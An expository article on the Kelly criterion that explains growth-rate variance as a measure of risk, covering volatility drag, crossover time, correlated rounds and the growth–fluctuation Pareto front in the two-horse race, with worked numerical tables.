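# Growth rate variance as a measure of risk in Kelly betting and compounding growth

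## Kelly's model of capital that compounds

The Kelly strategy, also called the Kelly criterion, is a rule for sizing repeated bets or investments when the proceeds of each round go into the next. John L. Kelly Jr., a researcher at Bell Laboratories, published it in 1956. A gambler who follows it chooses the stakes that maximize the average exponential growth rate of capital. Card players and fund managers have since adopted it, and biologists use the same mathematics for populations that live through good and bad seasons. The strategy's well-known drawback is that capital swings widely around its upward trend. The variance of the growth rate measures these swings, and researchers have worked out how much average growth a gambler must give up to reduce the variance. Both the average and the variance follow from a simple model in which each round multiplies the gambler's capital.

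### From products to sums

Let capital start at C₀, and let round i multiply it by a random factor Aᵢ. After n rounds it stands at

Cₙ = C₀ · A₁ · A₂ · … · Aₙ

Products of random numbers are awkward to handle. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln(Cₙ/C₀) = ln A₁ + ln A₂ + … + ln Aₙ

If the rounds are independent and alike, the law of large numbers applies to this sum: its average per round settles, with probability one, on the expected value of a single term. So the finite-time growth rate, (1/n) ln(Cₙ/C₀), tends to a fixed number

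g = E[ln A]

which is the mean growth rate. Over a long run capital behaves roughly like C₀eᵍⁿ. It grows without limit if g is above zero and dwindles towards nothing if g is below zero.

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) uses the logarithm because logarithms add up over repeated bets, which allows the law of large numbers to apply. The logarithm does not represent the value that the gambler sets on money. Kelly contrasts this case with a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week to bet with and forbids him to reinvest his winnings. This gambler's gains add instead of multiplying, so he should maximise his expected winnings by betting the whole dollar on the event with the highest expected return.

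### Why the average factor misleads

An example from Lacoste, Rivoire and Tourigny (2023), in *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty*, makes the difference concrete. In every round capital either doubles or falls to a third, with equal chance. The mean factor is ½ · 2 + ½ · ⅓ = 7/6, a gain of almost 17% per round. But the mean growth rate is

g = ½ ln 2 + ½ ln ⅓ = ½ ln(2/3) ≈ −0.203

and capital therefore shrinks, in the long run, by about 18% per round. After 20 rounds the mean capital is nearly 22 times the start, while the median (the level that half of all gamblers exceed) is less than a fiftieth of it. Only about 13% of gamblers are ahead at all.

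The mean is so high because of a few extraordinary runs. About one gambler in a million doubles twenty times in a row and ends with about a million times the starting money, and such fortunes raise the average. *Dynamical Optimization Theory of a Diversified Portfolio* contains the general result that, in its model, the mean of a compounding quantity always grows faster than its typical value because of extremely rare events.

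The geometric mean of the factors, eᵍ, describes the typical gambler, and here it is √(2/3) ≈ 0.82. It is never larger than the arithmetic mean, and equals it only if the factor does not vary. Fluctuation therefore reduces growth even when the arithmetic mean stays the same, which *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) treats as a basic property of compounding. The mean growth rate already penalizes risk, and the argument over growth-rate variance is about whether a gambler should penalize it further.

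Maximising expected wealth can make ruin almost certain. Ferguson, in *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games*, considers a bet offered on each of 20 days that doubles the stake with probability 2/3 and loses it with probability 1/3. Staking everything every day gives the highest expected fortune, 315 times the starting sum, but leaves the gambler with nothing with probability 0.9997.

### The horse race

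Kelly's own gambler had a private wire, a noisy channel that brought him the results of games while he could still place bets. Later writers usually set the model out as a horse race. Horse x wins with probability pₓ. The bookmaker pays 1/rₓ for each unit staked on the winner, so rₓ is the inverse of the odds, and a horse that pays 4 for 1 has r = 0.25. The gambler divides all his capital among the horses, with a share bₓ on horse x. When horse x wins, the other stakes are gone and capital changes by the factor bₓ/rₓ. Hence

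g = Σ pₓ ln(bₓ/rₓ)

where the sum runs over the horses.

Odds are called fair here, as in *Phase transitions in optimal betting strategies* (Dinis, Unterberger and Lacoste, 2020), when the inverse odds sum to one, so the bookmaker keeps nothing. Kelly used "fair" only for the stricter case in which the odds match the true probabilities. With fair odds, having to stake everything is no real constraint. A gambler who sets the stakes b equal to the inverse odds r gets back exactly the capital staked, whichever horse wins, so betting part of the money in those proportions has the same effect as holding it back. *Adaptive Strategies in Kelly's Horse Races Model* (Despons, Peliti and Lacoste, 2022) calls b = r the null strategy, though "risk-free stakes" is a clearer name.

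To find the stakes that grow fastest, write ln(bₓ/rₓ) as ln(pₓ/rₓ) − ln(pₓ/bₓ) and average over the horses:

g = D(p|r) − D(p|b), where D(p|q) = Σ pₓ ln(pₓ/qₓ)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a set of probabilities q is from the true probabilities p. It is the average of ln(pₓ/qₓ) over outcomes x drawn with probabilities p. It is zero if q and p agree and positive if they do not, because ln z is never more than z − 1. The sum Σ pₓ ln(qₓ/pₓ), which is −D(p|q), is therefore at most Σ (qₓ − pₓ) = 0, with equality only when q = p.

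The gambler controls only b, and b appears only in D(p|b). Growth is therefore highest when D(p|b) is zero, at

b = p

In Kelly's strategy, also called proportional betting, the gambler bets on each horse a share of capital equal to its chance of winning. The growth rate is then D(p|r).

Kelly's stakes do not depend on the odds, which evidently surprised him, but the growth rate g does. Take two horses with chances 0.75 and 0.25. If both have inverse odds of 0.5, Kelly's stakes give g ≈ 0.131. If the bookmaker raises the favourite's inverse odds r to 0.6, the same stakes give 0.050, and at r = 0.75 growth is zero. At r = 0.9 growth is back up to 0.092, because the outsider now pays ten for one. The gambler benefits from any gap between the odds and the true chances, in either direction.

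Despons and colleagues point out that if r is the bookmaker's own estimate of the chances, the growth rate is the bookmaker's error minus the gambler's, so capital grows only if the gambler knows the probabilities better than the bookmaker does. At even odds, if a gambler wrongly takes the favourite's chance to be 0.6 and bets accordingly, capital grows at 0.081 per race instead of 0.131, a loss of D(p|b) ≈ 0.050. The identity also holds for continuously adjusted portfolios. In *Objective and subjective entropy measures of portfolio suboptimality* (2026), the expected log wealth lost through a wrong portfolio equals the divergence between the true probabilities and those under which that portfolio would have been optimal.

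If the wire reports the winner of an evenly matched game correctly three times in four, the best growth rate is again 0.131, or 0.189 with base-two logarithms. The base-two rate equals the rate, in bits per game, at which the wire transmits information in Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Kelly had found a meaning for Shannon's rate that involved no coding of messages, which is why he titled his paper "A New Interpretation of Information Rate".

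If the bookmaker takes a cut, the best stakes depend on the odds as well as the probabilities. The inverse odds then sum to more than one, so cancelling bets lose money and the gambler does better to keep some cash. Suppose both horses in the example have r = 0.55. Kelly's procedure for this case gives a stake of about 44% of capital on the favourite and none on the outsider. The gambler keeps the remaining 56%, and growth falls to 0.086.

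### The biased coin

Much of the literature uses an even simpler game. A gambler stakes a fraction f of capital on a coin that wins with probability p and pays even money, and keeps the rest. Capital changes by the factor 1 + f after a win and 1 − f after a loss, so

g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

Setting the derivative p/(1 + f) − (1 − p)/(1 − f) to zero gives

f = 2p − 1

which is the difference between the chance of winning and the chance of losing. If p is one half or less, the best bet is none. For p = 0.75 the Kelly fraction is 0.5 and g ≈ 0.131, figures that Hakobyan and Lototsky (2025), in *Optimal Betting*, also use as their worked case. Capital grows by about 14% per round over the long run.

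The coin bet is equivalent to the two-horse race at even odds, where Kelly's stakes were 0.75 of the capital on the favourite and 0.25 on the outsider. Staking 0.25 on each horse returns half the capital whichever wins, so it amounts to holding that half back. The other half is bet on the favourite. This is why it makes sense for the gambler to back the outsider, even though that bet returns on average only half its stake.

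With p = 0.75, the effect of the fraction staked looks like this (capital in multiples of the start):

| Fraction staked, f | Mean capital after 20 rounds | Mean growth rate, g | Median capital after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 0.095 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 (Kelly) | 86.7 | 0.131 | 13.7 |
| 0.75 | 584 | 0.073 | 4.3 |
| 0.9 | 1,688 | −0.094 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 3,325 | −∞ | 0 |

The mean rises until f = 1, but the median peaks at the Kelly fraction and then falls sharply. A gambler with a three-in-four chance of winning each bet who stakes more than about 0.84 of their capital each time has a negative growth rate and goes broke in the long run. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage had noticed this critical fraction by the time Leo Breiman, a statistician at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote the paper that gave Kelly's strategy a firm theoretical basis.

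### What the strategy guarantees

When a Kelly gambler and a rival with different fixed stakes bet on the same races, the logarithm of the ratio of the Kelly gambler's fortune to the rival's rises by D(p|b) per race on average. By the law of large numbers, the ratio therefore goes to infinity. Kelly wrote that the gambler who maximises g will "eventually get ahead and stay ahead". With the coin at p = 0.75, if the rival stakes a quarter of their capital, the logarithm rises by about 0.035 per round on average, which amounts to a tenfold lead after about 65 rounds.

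Kelly admitted that this covered only rivals whose stakes never change. In 1961 Breiman's *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* let the rival's stakes depend on the whole history of play. In each round, the rival gives up some expected log growth by not betting as Kelly would. If these losses add up to infinity, the ratio of the Kelly gambler's fortune to the rival's grows without limit, with probability one. If their sum is finite, the ratio stays finite. Strategies with an infinite sum are called "essentially different" from Kelly's. Someone who bets recklessly for ten rounds, survives, and then switches to Kelly's stakes is not essentially different, and may stay ahead forever after a lucky start.

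Breiman also showed that Kelly's strategy is the quickest way to reach a distant target fortune. As the target grows, the extra expected time another strategy needs approaches its total shortfall in expected log growth relative to Kelly's, divided by the Kelly growth rate, under a mild technical condition on the payoffs.

Kelly betting also has a guarantee at finite times. In the horse race, each race multiplies the ratio of a rival's fortune to the Kelly gambler's by bₓ/pₓ. The expected value of this factor is Σ pₓ(bₓ/pₓ) = Σ bₓ = 1, so the ratio is not expected to rise. *Optimal strategies for repeated games* shows that the expected factor is at most one for a much wider class of random payoffs. The chance that a rival is ten times richer than the Kelly gambler at any set time is therefore no more than 10%. *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment*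 (Algoet and Cover, 1988) drops the assumption of independent and identical rounds and shows that, in any market, no strategy can keep beating the one that maximises expected log growth by an exponentially growing factor.

A cautious gambler might choose stakes to maximize the level that final capital reaches with a fixed probability. *Exact Finite-Horizon Quantile Kelly for Repeated Multi-Outcome Events* (2026) proves that, as the number of rounds grows, the best stakes for this goal converge to Kelly's and the growth rate converges to D(p|r). Every actual gambler plays a finite number of rounds, and the result does not show how far the best stakes differ from Kelly's when that number is large.

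### What it leaves out

None of these guarantees limits how much capital may fluctuate along the way. Strictly, a Kelly gambler never goes bankrupt, since each bet multiplies capital by a factor above zero. But Maclean, Thorp and Ziemba (2024), in *Long-term capital growth*, count the size of the bets as the strategy's main disadvantage. For the coin with p = 0.75, for example, the gambler bets half of all capital on every toss. Three losses in a row leave an eighth of the money, and the gambler then needs six wins to get back above the old level. In 100 tosses, the chance of at least one such losing streak is about 70%.

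The law of large numbers does not reveal such episodes because it concerns log capital divided by n. As n grows, the swings in this growth rate shrink to zero, but the swings in log capital keep widening, and log capital determines how much the gambler has to spend.

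## What the variance of the growth rate measures

One number, the growth-rate variance v, determines both how fast the swings in log capital widen and how fast the swings in the growth rate shrink. It is the variance of the logarithm of the one-round factor:

v = Var[ln A] = E[(ln A)²] − g²

Its square root s, the standard deviation, is in the same units as g. In the horse race ln A equals ln(bₓ/rₓ) when horse x wins, so v = Σ pₓ ln²(bₓ/rₓ) − g², which is zero for the risk-free stakes. The coin has only two possible values of ln A, and the variance of a two-valued quantity is p(1 − p) times the square of the gap between them:

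v(f) = p(1 − p) · [ln((1 + f)/(1 − f))]²

With p = 0.75 and the Kelly fraction f = 0.5, the gap is ln 3, which gives a variance v ≈ 0.226 and a standard deviation s ≈ 0.476. The mean growth rate is 0.131, so the standard deviation for a single toss is more than 3.5 times the mean. Hakobyan and Lototsky prove that v, unlike g, always rises with the fraction staked, for any distribution of returns.

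### How the variance scales with time

Log capital after n independent rounds is a sum of n independent terms, and the variances of independent terms add. Hence

Var[ln(Cₙ/C₀)] = n·v

which *On Feedback Control in Kelly Betting* (2020) proves as a lemma and suggests as an extra measure of risk for Kelly bettors. The finite-time growth rate is the same sum divided by n. Dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n², so the growth rate has variance v/n.

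The central limit theorem supplies the shape of the distribution. A sum of many independent terms is approximately normal, so

ln(Cₙ/C₀) ≈ n·g + √(n·v)·Z

where Z is a standard normal variable. The theorem needs v to be finite. Where it is infinite, as Hakobyan and Lototsky note, the fluctuations outgrow √n and are no longer normal.

For the Kelly bet on the coin the numbers run as follows:

| Rounds, n | Mean log capital | Standard deviation of log capital | Standard deviation of growth rate |
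|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.476 |
| 13 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.132 |
| 100 | 13.1 | 4.8 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 130.8 | 15.0 | 0.015 |

After 100 tosses the growth rate is fairly predictable, with a mean of 0.131 and a standard deviation of 0.048, but the capital is much less so. One standard deviation below the mean of log capital corresponds to about 4,100 times the starting sum, and one above it to about 56 million times.

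These variances are easy to confuse. Hirono and Hidaka (2015), in *Jarzynski-type equalities in gambling*, define the growth rate over n games but give its variance as the coin formula above, which lacks the factor 1/n and so is 100 times too large for 100 games. Dinis and colleagues describe their risk measure as the variance of the long-term growth rate after many races. That variance, v/n, tends to zero as n grows, and the standard deviation in their formulas is s, the value for a single race. Brockwell (2021), in *Fractional Growth Portfolio Investment*, avoids the ambiguity by dividing the variance of log capital over any interval by its length, which gives the same v for every interval. Lacoste and colleagues match this quantity with volatility in finance and with the growth-rate variance of a biological population.

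### Why not the variance of final wealth

The standard deviation of the capital itself, which a gambler might find a more natural measure, grows much faster than the mean. With the Kelly bet on the coin, it is about 255 times the starting sum after 20 tosses, which is three times the mean and nearly nineteen times the median. After 100 tosses it is 289 times the mean.

As with the mean, most of this spread comes from a few lucky runs. About 2.4% of gamblers win at least 19 of the 20 tosses, and they account for 84% of the mean square of final capital. Reducing this variance would therefore mostly mean giving up the largest gains. *Phenomenology of stochastic exponential growth* (2017) describes the same effect in geometric Brownian motion, the standard model of capital that compounds small random gains and losses continuously. When capital is divided by its mean, the variance of the ratio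 grows exponentially over time, while its distribution concentrates closer and closer to zero.

Several recent portfolio models therefore apply their risk measures to the logarithm of wealth. In *Dynamic growth-optimum portfolio choice under risk control* (2021), the investor weighs the expected log-return against a measure of its risk, and the best attainable log-return does not depend on initial wealth. *Dynamic portfolio selection under range value-at-risk with logarithmic returns* (2026) uses the finite-time growth rate itself and measures risk by averaging that rate's quantiles between two chosen levels.

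*Equilibrium Portfolio Selection under Utility-Variance Analysis of Log Returns in Incomplete Markets* (2025) keeps the variance as its measure of risk, which means the best plan today may no longer be the best plan tomorrow. This happens because variance measures distance from an expected outcome, which moves after every gain or loss. A gambler who commits to fixed stakes at the outset avoids the problem.

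### Markowitz's variance

The best-known use of variance as a measure of risk is Harry Markowitz's 1952 theory of portfolio selection. Markowitz recommended the portfolio with the least variance of return for a given expected return, as Bodnar, Ivasiuk and colleagues (2018) summarise it in *Mean-Variance Efficiency of Optimal Power and Logarithmic Utility Portfolios*. This return is the percentage gain over a single period, without compounding.

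For the coin the one-round return is +f or −f. Its mean is f(2p − 1) and its variance 4p(1 − p)f². At p = 0.75 the two ways of measuring reward and risk compare like this:

| Fraction staked, f | Mean return | Variance of return | Mean growth rate, g | Growth-rate variance, v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.047 | 0.095 | 0.049 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.131 | 0.226 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.422 | 0.073 | 0.710 |
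| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.608 | −0.094 | 1.63 |

For small bets the two variances are nearly equal, since ln(1 + x) is close to x when x is small. For large bets they differ, because a loss of 90% changes the logarithm much more than a gain of 90% does.

More importantly, the two criteria rule out different bets. Mean return and variance of return both rise with f, so by Markowitz's criterion every row of the table is efficient, including the last, which bankrupts the gambler in the long run. Judged by g and v, any f above 0.5 is a bad bet, because it gives less growth and more fluctuation than the Kelly fraction. Dinis and colleagues point out that for a gambler with no aversion to fluctuation, their trade-off between g and s leads to Kelly's strategy, while Markowitz's leads to the highest expected return, which here means staking everything.

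Kelly's portfolio still fits within Markowitz's theory. Brockwell points out that with continuous trading Kelly's formula solves a standard Markowitz problem, and Bodnar and colleagues give conditions under which the portfolio that maximises expected log wealth is mean-variance efficient, assuming approximately lognormal returns. The Kelly portfolio is then a point partway along Markowitz's frontier, corresponding to one particular degree of risk aversion, and the one-period theory gives no reason to choose that point over the others.

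Under the same lognormal assumption, Bodnar and colleagues' formulas convert between the variance of the one-period factor and the variance of the growth rate. If the factor has mean X and variance V, the growth rate has variance v = ln(1 + V/X²). A portfolio with an average annual return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20% has X = 1.08, V = 0.04 and v ≈ 0.034.

Applying mean and variance to compounded returns is an old idea. *Compound-Return Mean-Variance Efficient Portfolios Never Risk Ruin* looks at the average compound return over N periods, whose logarithmic counterpart is the finite-time growth rate. The main advantage, stated in the title, is that efficient portfolios never risk ruin, whereas the one-period version allows staking everything on a coin that may come up tails.

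### The crossover time

After n rounds the trend has raised log capital by n·g, and fluctuations have typically moved it by s√n in one direction or the other. The trend catches up with the fluctuations when the two are equal, at

n = (s/g)²

For the Kelly bet on the coin, this crossover time is (0.476/0.131)² ≈ 13 rounds. If the gambler stakes a quarter of their capital instead, it is about 5 rounds. Before the crossover, a gambler's result mostly reflects luck. After 13 tosses, 21% of Kelly gamblers have less money than they started with, compared with 8% of those who stake a quarter.

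The crossover is gradual. The trend takes four times as long to reach two standard deviations as it does to reach one, or 53 rounds for the Kelly bet.

The crossover time is close to 3 rounds for very small bets on this coin, rises to about 133 rounds at f = 0.75, and goes to infinity as f approaches 0.84, where the mean growth rate is zero.

Peters (2009), in *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity*, derives the same quantity for continuously traded investments and proposes it as a minimum investment horizon. With parameters resembling those of the US stock market, it is about 4.6 years. In another example, the growth rate is negative, and a steady loss emerges from the noise after about 75 time steps.

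Peters warns that comparing the records of similar portfolios takes much longer still. With the coin, the Kelly gambler's log capital grows faster than the quarter-staker's by 0.035 per toss on average, but the difference has a standard deviation of 0.255 per toss. The Kelly gambler's expected lead takes about 52 tosses to exceed its standard deviation, four times as long as the Kelly bet's own crossover time.

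The crossover time also governs how well a gambler can predict the date of reaching a distant target. Hakobyan and Lototsky give the limiting distribution of the waiting time, and it implies that

variance of waiting time ≈ expected waiting time × (s/g)²

To multiply capital by a thousand, the Kelly gambler needs about 53 tosses on average, with a standard deviation of 26. A gambler who stakes a quarter of capital on each toss needs about 72, with a standard deviation of 20. Kelly betting reaches the target sooner on average, but the number of tosses it takes varies more.

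### Does the growth rate already count the risk?

Fluctuations already lower the mean growth rate, so a penalty on the variance v may seem to count the same effect twice. Investors call this lost growth "volatility drag", and it rises faster than the stake. In Brockwell's example, a 10% loss followed by a 10% gain leaves the investor down 1%, and doubling the bet leaves the investor down 4%.

The size of the drag is easiest to see in continuous time. Suppose an asset has average return μ and volatility σ per unit of time, and the gambler keeps a fraction f of capital in it and the rest in cash that earns nothing. Over a very short interval dt, the return x on total capital has mean fμ·dt and mean square f²σ²·dt. Since ln(1 + x) ≈ x − x²/2 for small x, the logarithm of capital rises on average by fμ·dt − ½f²σ²·dt, with variance f²σ²·dt. Per unit of time, then,

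g = fμ − f²σ²/2 and v = f²σ²

The drag is exactly half of v. (In discrete rounds this is only approximate: for the Kelly coin the drag is 0.092 per toss and half of v is 0.113.)

*Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (2021) holds that the Kelly criterion needs no explicit term for risk, because a portfolio that is too risky ends up worth less in the long run. In *On Kelly Betting*, Hsieh and Barmish (2017) write more cautiously that the logarithm "automatically factors some degree of risk into the analysis".

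Both are right about g, but g describes only the centre of the distribution. In Peters's derivation, taking the logarithm of capital lowers the trend by σ²/2 and leaves the noise term unchanged. Volatility therefore slows typical growth and also makes the outcome uncertain around it. Two bets can have the same g and very different v.

On the coin, stakes of 0.25 and 0.70 both give a mean growth rate g of a little under 0.1, so someone who looked only at g would be almost indifferent between them. Their growth-rate variances, however, are 0.049 and 0.564. After 20 tosses, the median gambler has about seven times the starting sum with either stake. The range within one standard deviation of mean log capital is 2.5 to 18 times the starting sum for the smaller stake, and a quarter of the starting sum to 200 times it for the larger.

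The worry has some basis in the algebra. If γ is the risk weight on v, the objective becomes

g − γ·v = fμ − (½ + γ)·f²σ²

and the two deductions merge into one term. The ½ comes from compounding, and applies to every gambler who reinvests. The γ expresses aversion to uncertainty about the path, and a gambler may set it to zero. Whether anyone has good reason to set it above zero is a separate question, which the arithmetic of compounding cannot settle.

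In Peters's stock-market example, the riskless rate is 5% a year, the market returns 10% on average, and its volatility is 18%. An investor who doesn't borrow has a growth rate of 8.4%. Borrowing to hold the growth-optimal 1.54 times their capital in the market raises this to 8.9% after drag. But it also more than doubles v, from 0.032 to 0.077, and increases the crossover time from 4.6 to nearly 10 years.

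### When rounds are correlated

If one round's result affects the next, the variances no longer simply add. The variance of a sum also contains twice the covariance of every pair of terms, and each gap between rounds occurs about n times in n rounds. Dividing by n gives the long-run variance per round, which takes over the role of v:

v = Var[ln A₁] + 2 · Σ Cov(ln A₁, ln Aₖ), summed over k = 2, 3, …

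The formula requires the covariances to fall to zero quickly enough as the rounds get further apart. Correlation between rounds does not affect the mean growth rate for fixed stakes, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

Hakobyan and Lototsky work this out for a coin with a one-step memory. After a win, the next toss wins with probability 17/24, and after a loss, with probability 7/8. The coin still wins three tosses in four over the long run, so a gambler who always stakes half of their capital still has a growth rate of 0.131. But losses are less likely to follow one another than with independent tosses, so the swings partly cancel. The correlation between neighbouring tosses is ρ = −1/6, and each further step multiplies it by ρ again. Summing the covariances therefore multiplies the variance by (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) = 5/7. This lowers the long-run variance from 0.226 to 0.162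 and the crossover time from 13 rounds to about 9.

Runs of wins or losses have the opposite effect. With ρ = +1/2 and the same long-run share of wins, v triples and the crossover takes about 40 rounds. A gambler who estimated v from single rounds would miss this increase.

Hakobyan and Lototsky compare the negative correlation with cutting the stake on an ordinary coin from 0.50 to 0.43, which improves the ratio of g to s by the same amount. They mistakenly say that this cut reduces the growth rate by 25%. Their own formula gives g ≈ 0.128 at f = 0.43, against 0.131 at f = 0.50, a loss of about 2.4%. So a gambler facing independent tosses can get nearly the same reduction in variance while giving up very little growth.

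A gambler who notices the pattern should vary the stake. Dinis and colleagues show that in correlated races the Kelly strategy is to bet in proportion to the probabilities given the last result. For this coin, that means staking about 0.42 of capital after a win and 0.75 after a loss. The growth rate rises to 0.146, and the long-run variance is 0.158, slightly lower than with the fixed stake.

Correlation can also make v zero while volatility drag remains positive. Hakobyan and Lototsky consider a stock whose price keeps returning close to a fixed level, so holding it outright earns nothing over the long run. An investor who keeps a constant fraction f of capital in the stock, selling after rises and buying after falls, grows at σ²f(1 − f)/2, which is highest at f = 1/2. The drag is still f²σ²/2, which at f = 1/2 halves the growth rate the investor would otherwise have. Log capital differs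 from its trend only by f times the change in the log price. Because the price stays near its level, that difference does not widen with time, and the long-run variance v is zero.

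## The trade-off between growth and fluctuation with two outcomes

Below Kelly's stake, a higher mean growth rate g comes with a higher standard deviation s, so the choice of stake depends on how much the gambler minds fluctuation. Some stakes, though, have both a lower g and a higher s than some other stake, and any gambler can discard them.

### Ranking strategies by two goals

Pareto dominance is named after Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian economist and engineer. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and strictly better on at least one. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2024) gives the example of a buyer who wants a cheap, fast car. A BMW that costs €50,000 and reaches 210 km/h dominates a Lincoln that costs €60,000 and reaches 130 km/h. A Volkswagen Beetle that costs €3,000 and reaches 120 km/h neither dominates the BMW nor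 is dominated by it, because the Beetle is cheaper and the BMW is faster. The options that no other option dominates form the Pareto front.

The gambler wants high g and low s, so strategy A dominates strategy B if

g(A) ≥ g(B) and s(A) ≤ s(B)

with at least one of the two inequalities strict. On the coin that wins three times in four, staking half of capital dominates staking three quarters, but it does not dominate staking a quarter, which has less growth and less fluctuation. Replacing s with the variance v would not change the front, because the two always rise and fall together. Earlier work in finance used other measures of safety: *Growth Versus Security in Dynamic Investment Analysis* sets Kelly's criterion against strategies that, for example, minimise the probability of ruin.

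To find points on the front, the gambler can fold both goals into one by picking a risk weight a and maximising

g − a·s

If a is above zero, the winning strategy must be on the front, because any strategy that dominated it would score higher. But a strategy can be on the front without winning for any a. Emmerich and Deutz give the example of a rectangle that should have a large area and a small perimeter. Every square is on the front, since no other rectangle with the same perimeter has as large an area. But no square maximizes a weighted sum of the two goals, because area grows faster than perimeter, so a large enough square always scores higher. A theorem in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) rules this out when the front is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points never passes through better values than the front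 itself. The two-horse race meets that condition.

### Solving the two-horse race

Dinis and colleagues solve Kelly's race exactly for two horses at fair odds. The first horse wins with probability p and has inverse odds r, and the gambler stakes a share b of capital on it. The second horse has 1 − p, 1 − r and 1 − b. Capital changes by the factor b/r if the first horse wins and by (1 − b)/(1 − r) if the second does, so

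g(b) = p ln(b/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − b)/(1 − r))

The logarithm of the factor takes only two values. As with the coin, its standard deviation is the gap between them multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), or k for short:

s(b) = k · |ln(b/r) − ln((1 − b)/(1 − r))|

The gap closes at b = r, where s is zero. Differentiating both functions with respect to b gives

dg/db = (p − b)/(b(1 − b)) and ds/db = ±k/(b(1 − b))

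where the sign is plus if b is above r and minus if b is below it. Both derivatives have the same denominator, which therefore cancels when the gambler sets the derivative of g − a·s to zero. What remains is p − b = ±a·k, and the best stake is

b = p ± a·√(p(1 − p))

with the minus sign if p > r and the plus sign if p < r. In both cases the stake moves away from Kelly's p and towards the risk-free r, because that is the direction in which the gap between the two outcomes narrows. (Dinis and colleagues put weights α and 1 − α on g and s, so their ratio (1 − α)/α is the risk weight a.)

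Kelly's stake does not depend on the odds. Here the odds determine only the direction in which the stake moves as the risk weight a increases, and the point r where it stops. How far it moves before then depends only on p and a. The stake reaches r when a = |p − r|/k. For larger a, it stays at r and the gambler's capital is constant, which *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) describes as the choice of an extremely risk-averse bettor.

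Dinis and colleagues call the plus sign "overbetting" and the minus sign "underbetting", which can be misleading because these words refer only to the first horse. If p < r, the first horse has poor odds, and money placed on it mainly offsets the bet on the other horse, so "overbetting" on the first horse is the cautious choice.

### A worked example

Dinis and colleagues plot the case p = 0.2 and r = 0.4. The first horse is an outsider that wins one race in five and pays 2.5 for one, so a bet on it returns on average only half the stake. The favourite wins four races in five and pays about 1.67 for one, which returns on average a third more than the stake. Here k = 0.4, and the front consists of the stakes

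b = 0.2 + 0.4a

with a running from 0 to 0.5.

Kelly's gambler puts 0.2 of capital on the outsider and 0.8 on the favourite. As in the race at even odds, some of these stakes cancel out. The 0.2 on the outsider and 0.3 on the favourite keep half the capital safe whichever horse wins, and the other half is a bet on the favourite. Moving money to the outsider increases the safe part to 55% of capital at b = 0.22, 75% at b = 0.3 and all of it at b = 0.4.

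| Stake on outsider, b | Risk weight, a | Mean growth rate, g | Standard deviation, s | Growth given up | Fluctuation removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (Kelly) | 0 | 0.0915 | 0.392 | – | – |
| 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.0903 | 0.344 | 1.3% | 12% |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0845 | 0.277 | 7.7% | 29% |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.0658 | 0.177 | 28% | 55% |
| 0.35 | 0.375 | 0.0373 | 0.085 | 59% | 78% |
| 0.40 (risk-free) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

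The first small step away from Kelly reduces growth by 1.3% and fluctuation by 12%. Later steps give up more growth for the same reduction in fluctuation. The risk weight a is also the growth given up per unit reduction in s at each point, and it rises tenfold between b = 0.22 and the risk-free end.

Over 100 races, the step from 0.20 to 0.22 lowers the median capital from about 9,400 times the starting sum to 8,400 times. The level one standard deviation below the mean of log capital, which roughly one gambler in six fails to reach, rises from about 190 times the starting sum to 270 times. The level one standard deviation above the mean falls from about 477,000 times to 261,000 times. The step reduces the gains from good luck as well as the shortfalls from bad luck, because s measures deviations in both directions.

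The crossover time (s/g)², after which the trend outweighs the fluctuations, also shortens along the front, from about 18 races for Kelly's stakes to about 15 at b = 0.22 and 7 at b = 0.3.

A gambler who finds it hard to say what value of a they hold can pick a number of races n and maximise g − s/√n, the finite-time growth rate at one standard deviation below its mean, which means setting a = 1/√n. For 400 races, a is 0.05 and the best stake on the outsider is 0.22. The stake rises to 0.24 for 100 races and 0.28 for 25. With four races or fewer, the gambler takes no risk. The front doesn't depend on n, but the gambler's place on it moves closer to Kelly's stakes as n grows.

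### The shape of the front

Dinis and colleagues draw the front with g along the horizontal axis and s along the vertical one. Dividing ds/db by dg/db gives its slope:

ds/dg = k/|p − b| = 1/a

In the example, the slope is 2 at the risk-free end, 4 at b = 0.3 and 20 at b = 0.22, and it grows without bound as b approaches Kelly's 0.2. Because the slope keeps rising from the risk-free stake to Kelly's, the front is convex, and every point strictly between the two ends is the best choice for exactly one value of a.

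This isn't true of every bet. Hakobyan and Lototsky examine one that loses money half the time but has such a heavy tail of large gains that its mean return is infinite. Kelly's fraction for this bet is 0.5. The ratio of g to s is highest, at about 0.41, when the gambler stakes about a quarter of capital, and it falls to zero as the stake shrinks. The gambler therefore bets nothing when a is above 0.41 and stakes about a quarter of capital when a is slightly below it. Smaller stakes are also on the front, since both growth and fluctuation rise with the stake there, but they aren't optimal for any value of a. To reach them, the gambler has to cap s and maximise g under that cap.

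### Why the front is vertical at Kelly's point

The slope becomes infinite at Kelly's point because g is at its maximum there and s is not at any extreme. Close to a maximum a curve is flat, so a small step costs almost nothing. If the gambler moves the stake by a small distance h from p towards r, then approximately

growth given up ≈ h²/(2k²) and reduction in s ≈ h/k

For the step from 0.20 to 0.22, h is 0.02, and the formulas give a growth loss of 0.00125 and a reduction in s of 0.05. The exact figures are 0.0012 and 0.048. Halving the step halves the reduction in s but cuts the lost growth to a quarter, so a smaller step loses less growth per unit of reduction in s.

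Combining the two formulas removes both h and k:

growth given up ≈ ½ · (reduction in s)²

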